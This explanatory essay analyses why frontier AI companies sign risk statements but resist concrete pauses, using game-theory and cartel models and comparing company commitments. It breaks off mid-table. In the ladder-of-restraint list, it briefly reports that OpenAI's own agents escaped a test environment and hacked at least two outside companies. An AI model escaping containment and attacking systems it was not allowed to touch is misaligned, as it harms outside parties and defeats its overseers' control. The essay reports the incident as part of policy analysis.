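# Why frontier AI firms endorse statements of risk but resist concrete voluntary restraints

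## The gap between what AI companies say and what they will agree to

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the heads of several have warned publicly that the technology they are building could kill people on a vast scale, possibly everyone. Over the same period, they have mostly declined concrete proposals to stop or slow down.

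A risk statement is a public declaration that AI poses grave danger, and signing one doesn't commit a company to any specific action. A voluntary restraint is a specific limit on training, releasing or using models that a company accepts without being legally required to. A restraint is unilateral if a company adopts it regardless of what its rivals do, and coordinated if competing companies agree to it.

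The three most important companies here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, who used to work at OpenAI, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, makes the Gemini models, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google. The next most important are Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

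A company-by-company record compiled in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, shows that some AI leaders warn of disaster much more than others. Amodei warns often and in detail. Hassabis warns in interviews, while Pichai told a Paris summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Musk has put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 percent. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but ten years later he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of existential risk "complete B.S.", and the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud rarely discuss it. The question of why firms endorse statements of risk but resist restraints is therefore mainly about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

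### Four public statements

| Statement | Request | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk of extinction | All three signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | None signed |
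| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government help in building the means to slow down later | Amodei signed; OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

The oldest of these is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue, because the request covered only the largest training runs at a very small number of firms.

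In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. A month later, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted that statement and responded, "That point is now."

Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, 2023). By September the institute counted more than 30,000. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Musk had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, according to Fortune (2023).

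Pichai gave the most enduring reason for not pausing AI development. When a podcast host asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments, as Mollman reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (2023).

Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Gizmodo reported that he accepted that safety standards had to rise with capability but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". He also said at the event that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4. Because signing would have changed little in the company's schedule that month, Altman seems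 to have been turning down the commitment itself.

Hassabis objected more thoroughly. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) quotes him arguing that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody would have monitored them, and that a long moratorium could backfire. In his view, chips and data centres would keep improving while training was paused, so when the ban ended, a lone programmer might be able to build what can now be built only by a handful of laboratories, whose leaders at least know one another.

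Others worried about China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause "will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is a fair answer, but it would not apply to a pause of several years.

Two months after the letter, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a different document, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, two senior Microsoft executives, the heads of Inflection AI and Stability AI, and two co-founders of xAI. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the total above 350. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon had signed.

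The sentence neither calls for a pause nor gives anyone a duty. Altman had found the earlier letter lacking in nuance, and Fortune (2023) remarked that 22 words hardly supplied it. Hassabis told Mallaby that he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk, though he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits. That is a good reason to sign, but signing did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

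In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger request, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than all of humanity. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, along with "strong public buy-in". More than 130,000 people have signed. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among them, but no one from the leadership of these companies. It lists no one at Meta, although the institute's newsletter mentions Meta researchers among the signatories.

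One chief executive on that tally, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign. His signature counts against the assumption that Chinese developers would never consider a ban. But it is only a signature, and a firm that does not expect to build superintelligence first has the least to lose from a ban on it.

### What the executives say they would accept

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, and added that this "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei expected human-level AI within a year or two, but wished Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years were correct. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. He replied that he could not because of "geopolitical adversaries building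 the same technology at a similar pace", according to the Forum's transcript. He said that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get, but that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would come down to "competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

In another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined. "I think so," he said, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. This is a shift from his remarks to Mallaby, when he suggested that even a moratorium everyone observed could be dangerous if it lasted long enough. But nobody was in a position to hold him to his answer, because it depended on every company and country taking part.

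The conditional offer became a collective one in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which in the industry now means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

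Support was uneven across companies. A count that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, with SpaceX notably absent. The letter requests an option, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the text understated the danger. thezvi replied that softer wording is how one gets this many important people to sign. That is probably right, but it is also a reason not to read much into the signatures.

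### A ladder of restraint

Asking whether AI companies "accept restraint" gets nowhere until someone names the restraint. Roughly from cheap to expensive, the options are these.

1. Statement. The company's leaders say that the danger is real, as they did in May 2023.
2. Disclosure. The company publishes facts that it could have kept to itself. In June 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and in July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
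3. Testing. The company checks a model for dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Anthropic for Claude 2, or lets outsiders check. A demanding version brings in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's systems and offices, much like that of employees.
4. Conditional pause. The company promises to stop training or release if a model crosses a stated danger threshold before safeguards are ready. Such promises usually sit in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one until the company dropped it, partly on the ground, Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".
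5. Unilateral pause. One company actually stops. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the July break-in.
6. Coordinated pause. Competitors stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on frontier developers, sets out a scheme in which tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger the stop. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.
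7. Enforceable agreement. Someone outside the companies verifies compliance and punishes cheating. The October 2025 prohibition would need this, and some experts have nuclear arms control in mind as the model.

*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. However, agreeing in a survey is closer to making a statement than to pausing development.

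The order is only approximate. A two-week unilateral pause may burden a company less than a thorough testing regime, so duration matters as much as type. A company might also prefer an enforceable agreement to a unilateral pause, because the agreement would restrain its rivals too. Many steps on the ladder are forms of self-regulation, meaning rules an industry writes and applies to itself, and other industries have tried several of them.

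### Five explanations

Perhaps companies make these statements because they are useful and require no sacrifice. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes nothing from the sender and binds nobody. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives warned of extinction in 2023 to draw lawmakers away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and to present themselves as the only people able to control their systems. He notes that none of the executives who called for the March moratorium followed it. If he is right, we would expect companies to issue more warnings when regulation is close, stay vague about who must do what, and issue fewer warnings once they are no longer useful. We would also expect them to fight any law that turns a warning into a duty.

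Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the timing and the benefit to the companies, and has no document that shows it. Meta had as much to lose from regulation as anyone, yet it dismissed the danger. There is also some evidence that the warnings are sincere. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, Fortune (2026) reported. But sincerity does not settle the matter, because people can mean a statement and still find it easy to make.

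Executives' preferred explanation is competition. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by continuing. If its rivals stop, it takes the lead, and if they continue, it avoids falling behind. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A company that continues while others stop is a free rider, because it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself. The less careful rival may be in the same city or in China. If this explanation is right, we should expect companies to refuse to stop alone but welcome limits that bind everyone. We should also expect them to put effort into verification, because nobody can trust a deal without it, and to be somewhat more willing to slow down when they are far ahead. Competition does not easily explain why a company would say it would stop if the others did, then lobby against a rule that would make them stop.

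Stopping together may also be illegal. Antitrust, or competition, law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and an agreement to delay better products might look like one. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", noted that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out between them could attract antitrust scrutiny. If the law is the real obstacle, one would expect companies to ask the legislature or government for an exemption and use it once they have it. Meanwhile, one would expect them to adopt unilateral limits more readily, since those require no agreement.

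The companies may also doubt that a pause would help. Hassabis raised objections of this kind in 2023, and a person can consistently hold them while fearing extinction. A company with sincere doubts should reject a pause even if all its rivals had joined, or else specify the length, scope and monitoring that would change its mind. It should also spend heavily on whatever it thinks works better. Its objections should stay the same when the commercial stakes change, though this is the hardest sign for outsiders to check.

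The final explanation is money. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. That same week, Transformer reported that OpenAI was seeking more than $50 billion from investors. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to AI by July. A company that has persuaded investors to expect this kind of growth cannot easily announce a year-long pause. If money is decisive, we should expect companies to keep any restraint short, apply it to models that earn little, and accept less of it as a fundraising round approaches. We should also expect Google, which has large profits from other businesses, to find slowing down easier than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

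Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some reinforce others. Investors punish a pause more severely when a rival is ready to take the company's customers, and antitrust law is an obstacle only for companies that would otherwise cooperate. Some of the explanations can still be told apart. A binding law on every developer would solve both the competition and antitrust problems, so a company that still opposes it must have some other reason, whether money, doubt about that particular law, or never having meant its statements about risk.

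In the second half of 2026 the companies did accept some limited restraints. OpenAI halted some training, and Anthropic adopted short delays of its own. The question is therefore which kinds of restraint they accept and why.

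## Economic models of signing, defecting and holding together

A company that cares only about profit may still have good reason to sign a public statement, because signing can make a costly law less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled the general case, in which consumers can win a law only by organising and lobbying for it, which is expensive. Firms can prevent the law by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the campaign.

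Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 70 ahead. If the firms volunteer a restraint worth 71, a law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less the firms need to offer to avoid a law. If campaigning cost 95, a restraint worth 6 would be enough.

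A company gains from a voluntary step if the cost of the law, multiplied by the fall in its probability, is greater than the cost of the step. Suppose the law would cost the company 500. Signing a statement costs 1 and makes the law one percentage point less likely, which is worth 5, so the company signs. A pause costs 200 and makes the law 20 percentage points less likely, which is worth only 100, so the company refuses. It would agree to the pause only if pausing cut the chance of the law by more than 40 percentage points, or if the law would cost more than 1,000. The company applies the same rule to both decisions, and the rule doesn't include its beliefs about the danger.

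The companies also face a free rider problem. A pause by one makes the law less likely for all of them, so each would prefer that a rival pause instead.

This model fits small but real restraints better than it fits the extinction statement of May 2023. Maxwell and colleagues, who measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, found that firms released less toxic waste as that threat grew. But a company that announces that its product might kill everyone could easily make a law more likely. If signing raised the chance of the law by one point, the company in the example would lose 6, and a company that cared only about avoiding the law would stay silent. The model can explain signing only if the signature changes what kind of law is passed or who helps write it.

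### Laws that hurt rivals more

Companies sometimes want to be regulated by law. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a dominant firm can profit from something that raises every firm's costs, including its own, if it raises smaller rivals' costs more. The rivals cut back production, the market price rises, and the dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a compulsory testing regime adds 2 to a large AI developer's cost per unit sold and 10 to a small developer's, and the price rises by 4 once the small developers have cut back. The large developer then earns 2 more per unit than before the rule.

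Raising a competitor's costs is more attractive than a price war because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if its rivals survive. Salop and Scheffman give mandatory product standards as an example of how a dominant firm could exclude rivals at almost no cost to itself.

A leading company's incentive to support a rule depends on what the rule requires. Testing and licensing have large fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than its smaller rivals. The pause proposed in March 2023 would have hurt the leader instead, because it would have stopped OpenAI from training anything more powerful than GPT-4 while its competitors caught up. A leading company that wanted to hurt its rivals would therefore support licences and oppose that pause, whatever it thought about extinction.

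Such rules often attract sincere supporters as well. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named the alliance after two groups that supported Sunday closing laws in the United States. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they shut competing bars and liquor stores. Yandle had joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules he was criticising, and occasionally feared that he would get rid of them. His oldest example is London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century obtained a provision in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth to have the same dimensions as theirs.

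In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large companies that expect a rule to burden their smaller competitors. Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It is crude partly because it can't be used to judge whether the Baptists are right. A bootlegger's support for a Sunday law is no evidence that alcohol is harmless. The theory also sorts people into two groups, whereas an AI company can employ many people who both fear AI and stand to gain from a licensing law.

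### Two versions of the race

So far the company has not had to consider what its rivals would do during a pause. Now suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

**The prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A is better off by 1 if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

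Talking does not help them cooperate. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, considered a player in this position who promises to cooperate and asks the other to do the same. The speaker has no reason to keep the promise even if the listener believes it, and the listener has no reason to cooperate even if the promise is sincere.

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a company that races alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because it still risks a disaster that would wipe out its own profits.

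**The assurance game**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both companies are pausing, neither can gain by switching to racing, which makes this what game theorists call an equilibrium. Both racing is also an equilibrium, because a company that pauses alone gets 1 instead of 2. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A should pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. At exactly two-thirds, pausing and racing both give A an average of 2⅓.

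The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to pause would prove very little, even though both companies now want the same outcome. Suppose A secretly intends to race. It will get 2.5 if B pauses and 2 if B races, so it will promise to pause in order to get B to pause. An honest A would make the same promise, so B learns nothing from hearing it.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to pause is self-committing but not self-signalling in the assurance game, and is neither in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in the assurance game.

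Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 participants in Barcelona, almost all of them students. In the main version, one member of each pair wrote down their intended move, and then both members chose. In assurance games, 95 percent of the messages promised cooperation, and both players cooperated in 282 of the 315 cases that followed such a promise. When nobody could send a message, both cooperated only 13 to 21 percent of the time, depending on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 79 percent of the time but kept only about one promise in ten. Both players cooperated in one of the 71 cases that began with a promise.

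That is strong evidence against the pure form of Aumann's argument, at least for students playing for about $10. But messages were less reliable in an earlier experiment that Charness describes, where both players sent messages and a lone defector did nearly as well as players who both cooperated. Players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but chose it 42 percent of the time. Without messages, players cooperated 19 percent of the time.

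Whether senders choose their move before or after writing the message also seems to matter. When Charness made them choose first, both they and their partners behaved less predictably and more as Aumann expected. If a company has already bought its chips and scheduled its next training run when its chief executive says he would favour a pause, it is in much the same position as those senders.

Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos could help a lot if the industry's payoffs are those of an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would help about as much as the students' promises.

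### Which version describes the industry

In the best-known early model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain the "race to the bottom" that can follow. When one company cuts its spending on safety and moves up the expected ranking, the others cut theirs to recover their places. They all finish roughly where they started in the ranking, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

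Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not behave like this. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts, customers and the industry's own rules penalize drug companies for safety failures. AI companies had weaker incentives of this kind.

They then listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each one corresponds to a number in the assurance game.

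| Condition | What it means | In the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | The chance that must exceed two-thirds |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both cooperate | 3 |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | 1 |
| Low advantage | A company that defects alone gains little | 2.5 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both defect | 2 |

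Changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a company needs from two-thirds to one-half. Low advantage also explains the difference between the two tables, because cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 turned the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game.

A risk statement describes a harm that the companies would share. If Hassabis learns that Altman really expects a race to end in disaster, he can infer that Altman puts a low value on both companies racing and is therefore more likely to pause. Statements are better suited to conveying such beliefs than to making promises. But Aumann's objection still applies, because a company that thought the danger was small would also have reason to make the statement, to frighten its rivals.

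In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the level of danger determines which of the two versions of the race firms face. Two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and further development raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low compared with the profits from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

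Rivalry also changes how much danger the firms will tolerate. In one example, a firm's profit depends on its own technology and its market share. If market shares are fixed, the firms stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If better technology wins market share, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), shows how high the risk of an AI disaster must be for firms to sustain restraint. Two firms choose their speed and can change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing everything. Pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety research, can last only if the disaster rate is at least as high as the extra profit growth the firms would get by racing together.

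The lower bound of Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is 10 percent over a decade, or about 1 percent a year. If racing carries that risk every year, two firms that cared only about profit could not sustain pacing when racing would add more than about one percentage point to their annual profit growth. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year.

The models' most useful result for explaining the gap between statements and restraints is that an executive can sincerely believe in a terrifying risk while the company stays in the prisoner's dilemma. A 10 percent chance of extinction, however horrifying to the executive, only modestly reduces expected profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace development if they counted even some of the losses to society. The outcome in these models therefore depends a great deal on how much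 companies care about something other than profit.

At higher levels of danger, pacing can sustain itself, and a leader may even gain by slowing down alone. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Pacing then becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1 both pacing and racing can sustain themselves. At 0.9, for example, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival keeps racing, so short unilateral delays would make sense without any agreement.

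Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because a firm that matches its pace gives up less growth. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of racing speed, the thresholds in this example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Some authors reject the prisoner's dilemma altogether. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who recommend racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a company that raced would be misjudging its own interests, and better information might change its mind. The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models safe developers as bearing an extra cost and moving more slowly, and distinguishes races with a near finish line from those with a distant one. Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead,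 and that the first company into a market often does worse than those that follow. They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but acknowledge that this may be wrong.

People may also race for reasons that a payoff table leaves out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the experiment and an accompanying model, early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind appeared to cause unsafe choices, in addition to people's taste for risk. The risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm careful companies, so caution should be less rewarding outside the laboratory.

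### A coordinated pause as a cartel

The payoff tables describe a single choice, but a pause of any length is a series of choices. Each month, every company has to decide again whether to keep to it. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit output and are then tempted to sell more than their share. (Whether the law would treat a pause as a cartel is a separate question.)

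In a simple model, each company earns C per period while everyone complies. A company that secretly defects earns D per period until the others find out, which takes L periods. The agreement then collapses, and everyone earns N per period after that. D is larger than C, and C is larger than N. Each company weights next period's profit by δ (delta) relative to this period's, so a δ of 0.9 means that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

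Complying for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth D for L periods and N afterwards, which adds up to [D(1 − δ^L) + Nδ^L]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is what a defector gains in each period before detection, and the denominator is how far its profit falls once the others find out.

Suppose C is 10, D is 18 and N is 6. The fraction is 8/12, or two-thirds, so the company complies only if profit at the moment of detection counts for at least two-thirds as much as profit today. With a δ of 0.8 and detection after two periods, complying is worth 50 and defecting is worth 51.6, so the company cheats. With a δ of 0.9 and the same delay, complying is worth 100 and defecting 82.8, so it complies.

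All this assumes that the defector loses its lead when the agreement collapses. An AI company might keep part of that lead, because a better model could help it win customers, attract researchers or build the next model. The table shows the smallest δ at which a company would keep to the agreement if it earns 6, 9 or 11 per period after its defection is detected.

| Periods before detection | Defector then earns 6 | Defector then earns 9 | Defector then earns 11 |
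|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | None is enough |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.94 | None is enough |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | None is enough |

The last column shows that if cheating wins a lasting lead worth more than C, the defector earns more than 10 in every period, before and after detection, so it won't comply however patient it is. A patient company has even more reason to cheat, because it cares more about the profits the lead will bring in later years.

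Expectations about AI also affect δ. A company gives little weight to future rounds of an agreement if it expects few of them. If human-level AI is as close as Amodei suggested at Davos, and would settle the competition, the threat of the agreement collapsing afterwards does little to deter defection. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single choice than a repeated one, and so reduce the incentive to cooperate. The executives who expect the most from AI in the near future may therefore find a pause hardest to sustain, even if they also fear AI the most.

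The formula also requires C to be larger than N. An ordinary cartel meets this condition easily because its members profit from raising prices together. A pause on AI training might save the companies some money on computing power and reduce the risk of disaster, but they would also give up growth. If they all expect to earn more by racing than by pausing together, they have no agreement to enforce, and a verification system would not change their preference for racing.

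### What verification and the number of companies change

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main difficulty for a cartel is catching members who cheat in secret. The other members have to infer secret price cuts from shifts in sales. AI companies have a similar problem, because a rival can train and use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. A firm sees what its rival has deployed, but not what it has built since. In the meantime, the rival can race ahead and build a lead that lasts even after it is discovered. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. If we put a constant disaster rate into their formula, with the growth rates used above and a discount rate of 3, that maximum is zero at a disaster rate of 0.5, about 0.2 at 0.7, and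 about 0.6 at 0.9. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At disaster rates of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that firms need less verification when they fear disaster more.

Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for danger, as an example. A company can gain by letting evaluators in because its openness gives its rival a reason to keep pacing.

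But more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops racing. If trust is low, both race until disaster arrives. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and while both wait, neither stops. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still. Partial improvements in verification could therefore do some harm.

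An agreement is harder to sustain with more companies. Suppose that a market is worth the same total profit however many companies share it, that a defector can take all of it for one period, and that nobody earns anything after the agreement collapses. The smallest discount factor δ that sustains cooperation among n companies is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

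Each company also has less reason to trust that all its rivals will comply as the number of companies grows. Suppose each company is 95 percent likely to comply, independently of the others, and a single defector spoils the pause. With three companies, each can be about 90 percent confident that both rivals will comply. With ten, that confidence falls to 63 percent, below the two-thirds required in the assurance game.

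This helps explain Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out once China was out of the race, since cooperation is about the easiest between two companies whose leaders know each other. But they would still be competing with OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

Negotiating is a form of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin discuss a company that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A company that planned to cheat would also want the offer accepted, since it would profit while the other held back, unless a failed agreement would leave it worse off than if nobody had tried. So an offer to pause would be more believable from a company that had ensured in advance that defecting would hurt it, for instance by giving evaluators the right to publish what they found.

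### Telling the models apart

Several of these models can produce the same behaviour, but they differ on some points that outsiders can observe.

Restraints that companies adopt to prevent a law should come and go with the threat of one, as insincere warnings would. The bootlegger explanation, that companies want a law that burdens their rivals, can be tested by the exemptions in the laws they support. A law that binds only the largest developers and exempts small ones gives a large company no such advantage, so a large company's support for it would count against the explanation. Support only for laws without the exemption would count in its favour.

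A company's attitude to inspection is a good way to distinguish the two versions of the race. In the assurance game, a company wants its rivals to be confident that it is pausing, so it should be willing to pay for inspectors in its own offices. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would like to inspect its rivals without being inspected itself. A company that calls for verification in general but refuses to let inspectors in looks more like it is playing the prisoner's dilemma.

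If the cartel model is right, any agreements that appear should involve few companies, cover things that are easy to observe, and come up for renewal often. They should also be easiest to reach when no member can turn a few months of cheating into a permanent lead.

All these tests are weakened by the fact that nobody outside the companies knows the payoffs. After seeing a company race, a modeler can easily choose payoffs that make racing rational. Even the basic effect of a pause is in dispute. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so stopping ends it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI model that is ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up. Someone who holds the second view has less to gain from stopping and more reason to spend money on safety research.

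The models also treat each company as a single actor with a single goal. Askell and colleagues assume for much of their analysis that companies care only about profit. They consider this implausible but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. A real AI company has a chief executive who may fear extinction, investors who may not, and researchers who can resign. When a chief executive says he would stop if others did, his board and investors might not let him, so a rival deciding whether to trust him also has to guess whether they would.

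## What the companies promised, and whether they kept it

A rival unsure whether a chief executive could really stop might start with the company's written commitments. Six texts matter most: the commitments leading companies made to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the accord six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. How tightly a text binds a company depends on what triggers the duty, what the company must then do, who judges, who may change the text and what happens after a breach.

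| Text | Trigger | Duty | Judge | Who may change it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A model stronger than those of mid-2023 | Test it, protect it, report on it | The company | No procedure | No penalty |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Risk reaches a threshold the company has set | Reduce the risk, or don't develop or deploy | The company | The company sets its own thresholds | No penalty |
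| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards before release, and for Critical during development too | Executives, whom a board committee can overrule | OpenAI | No outside penalty |
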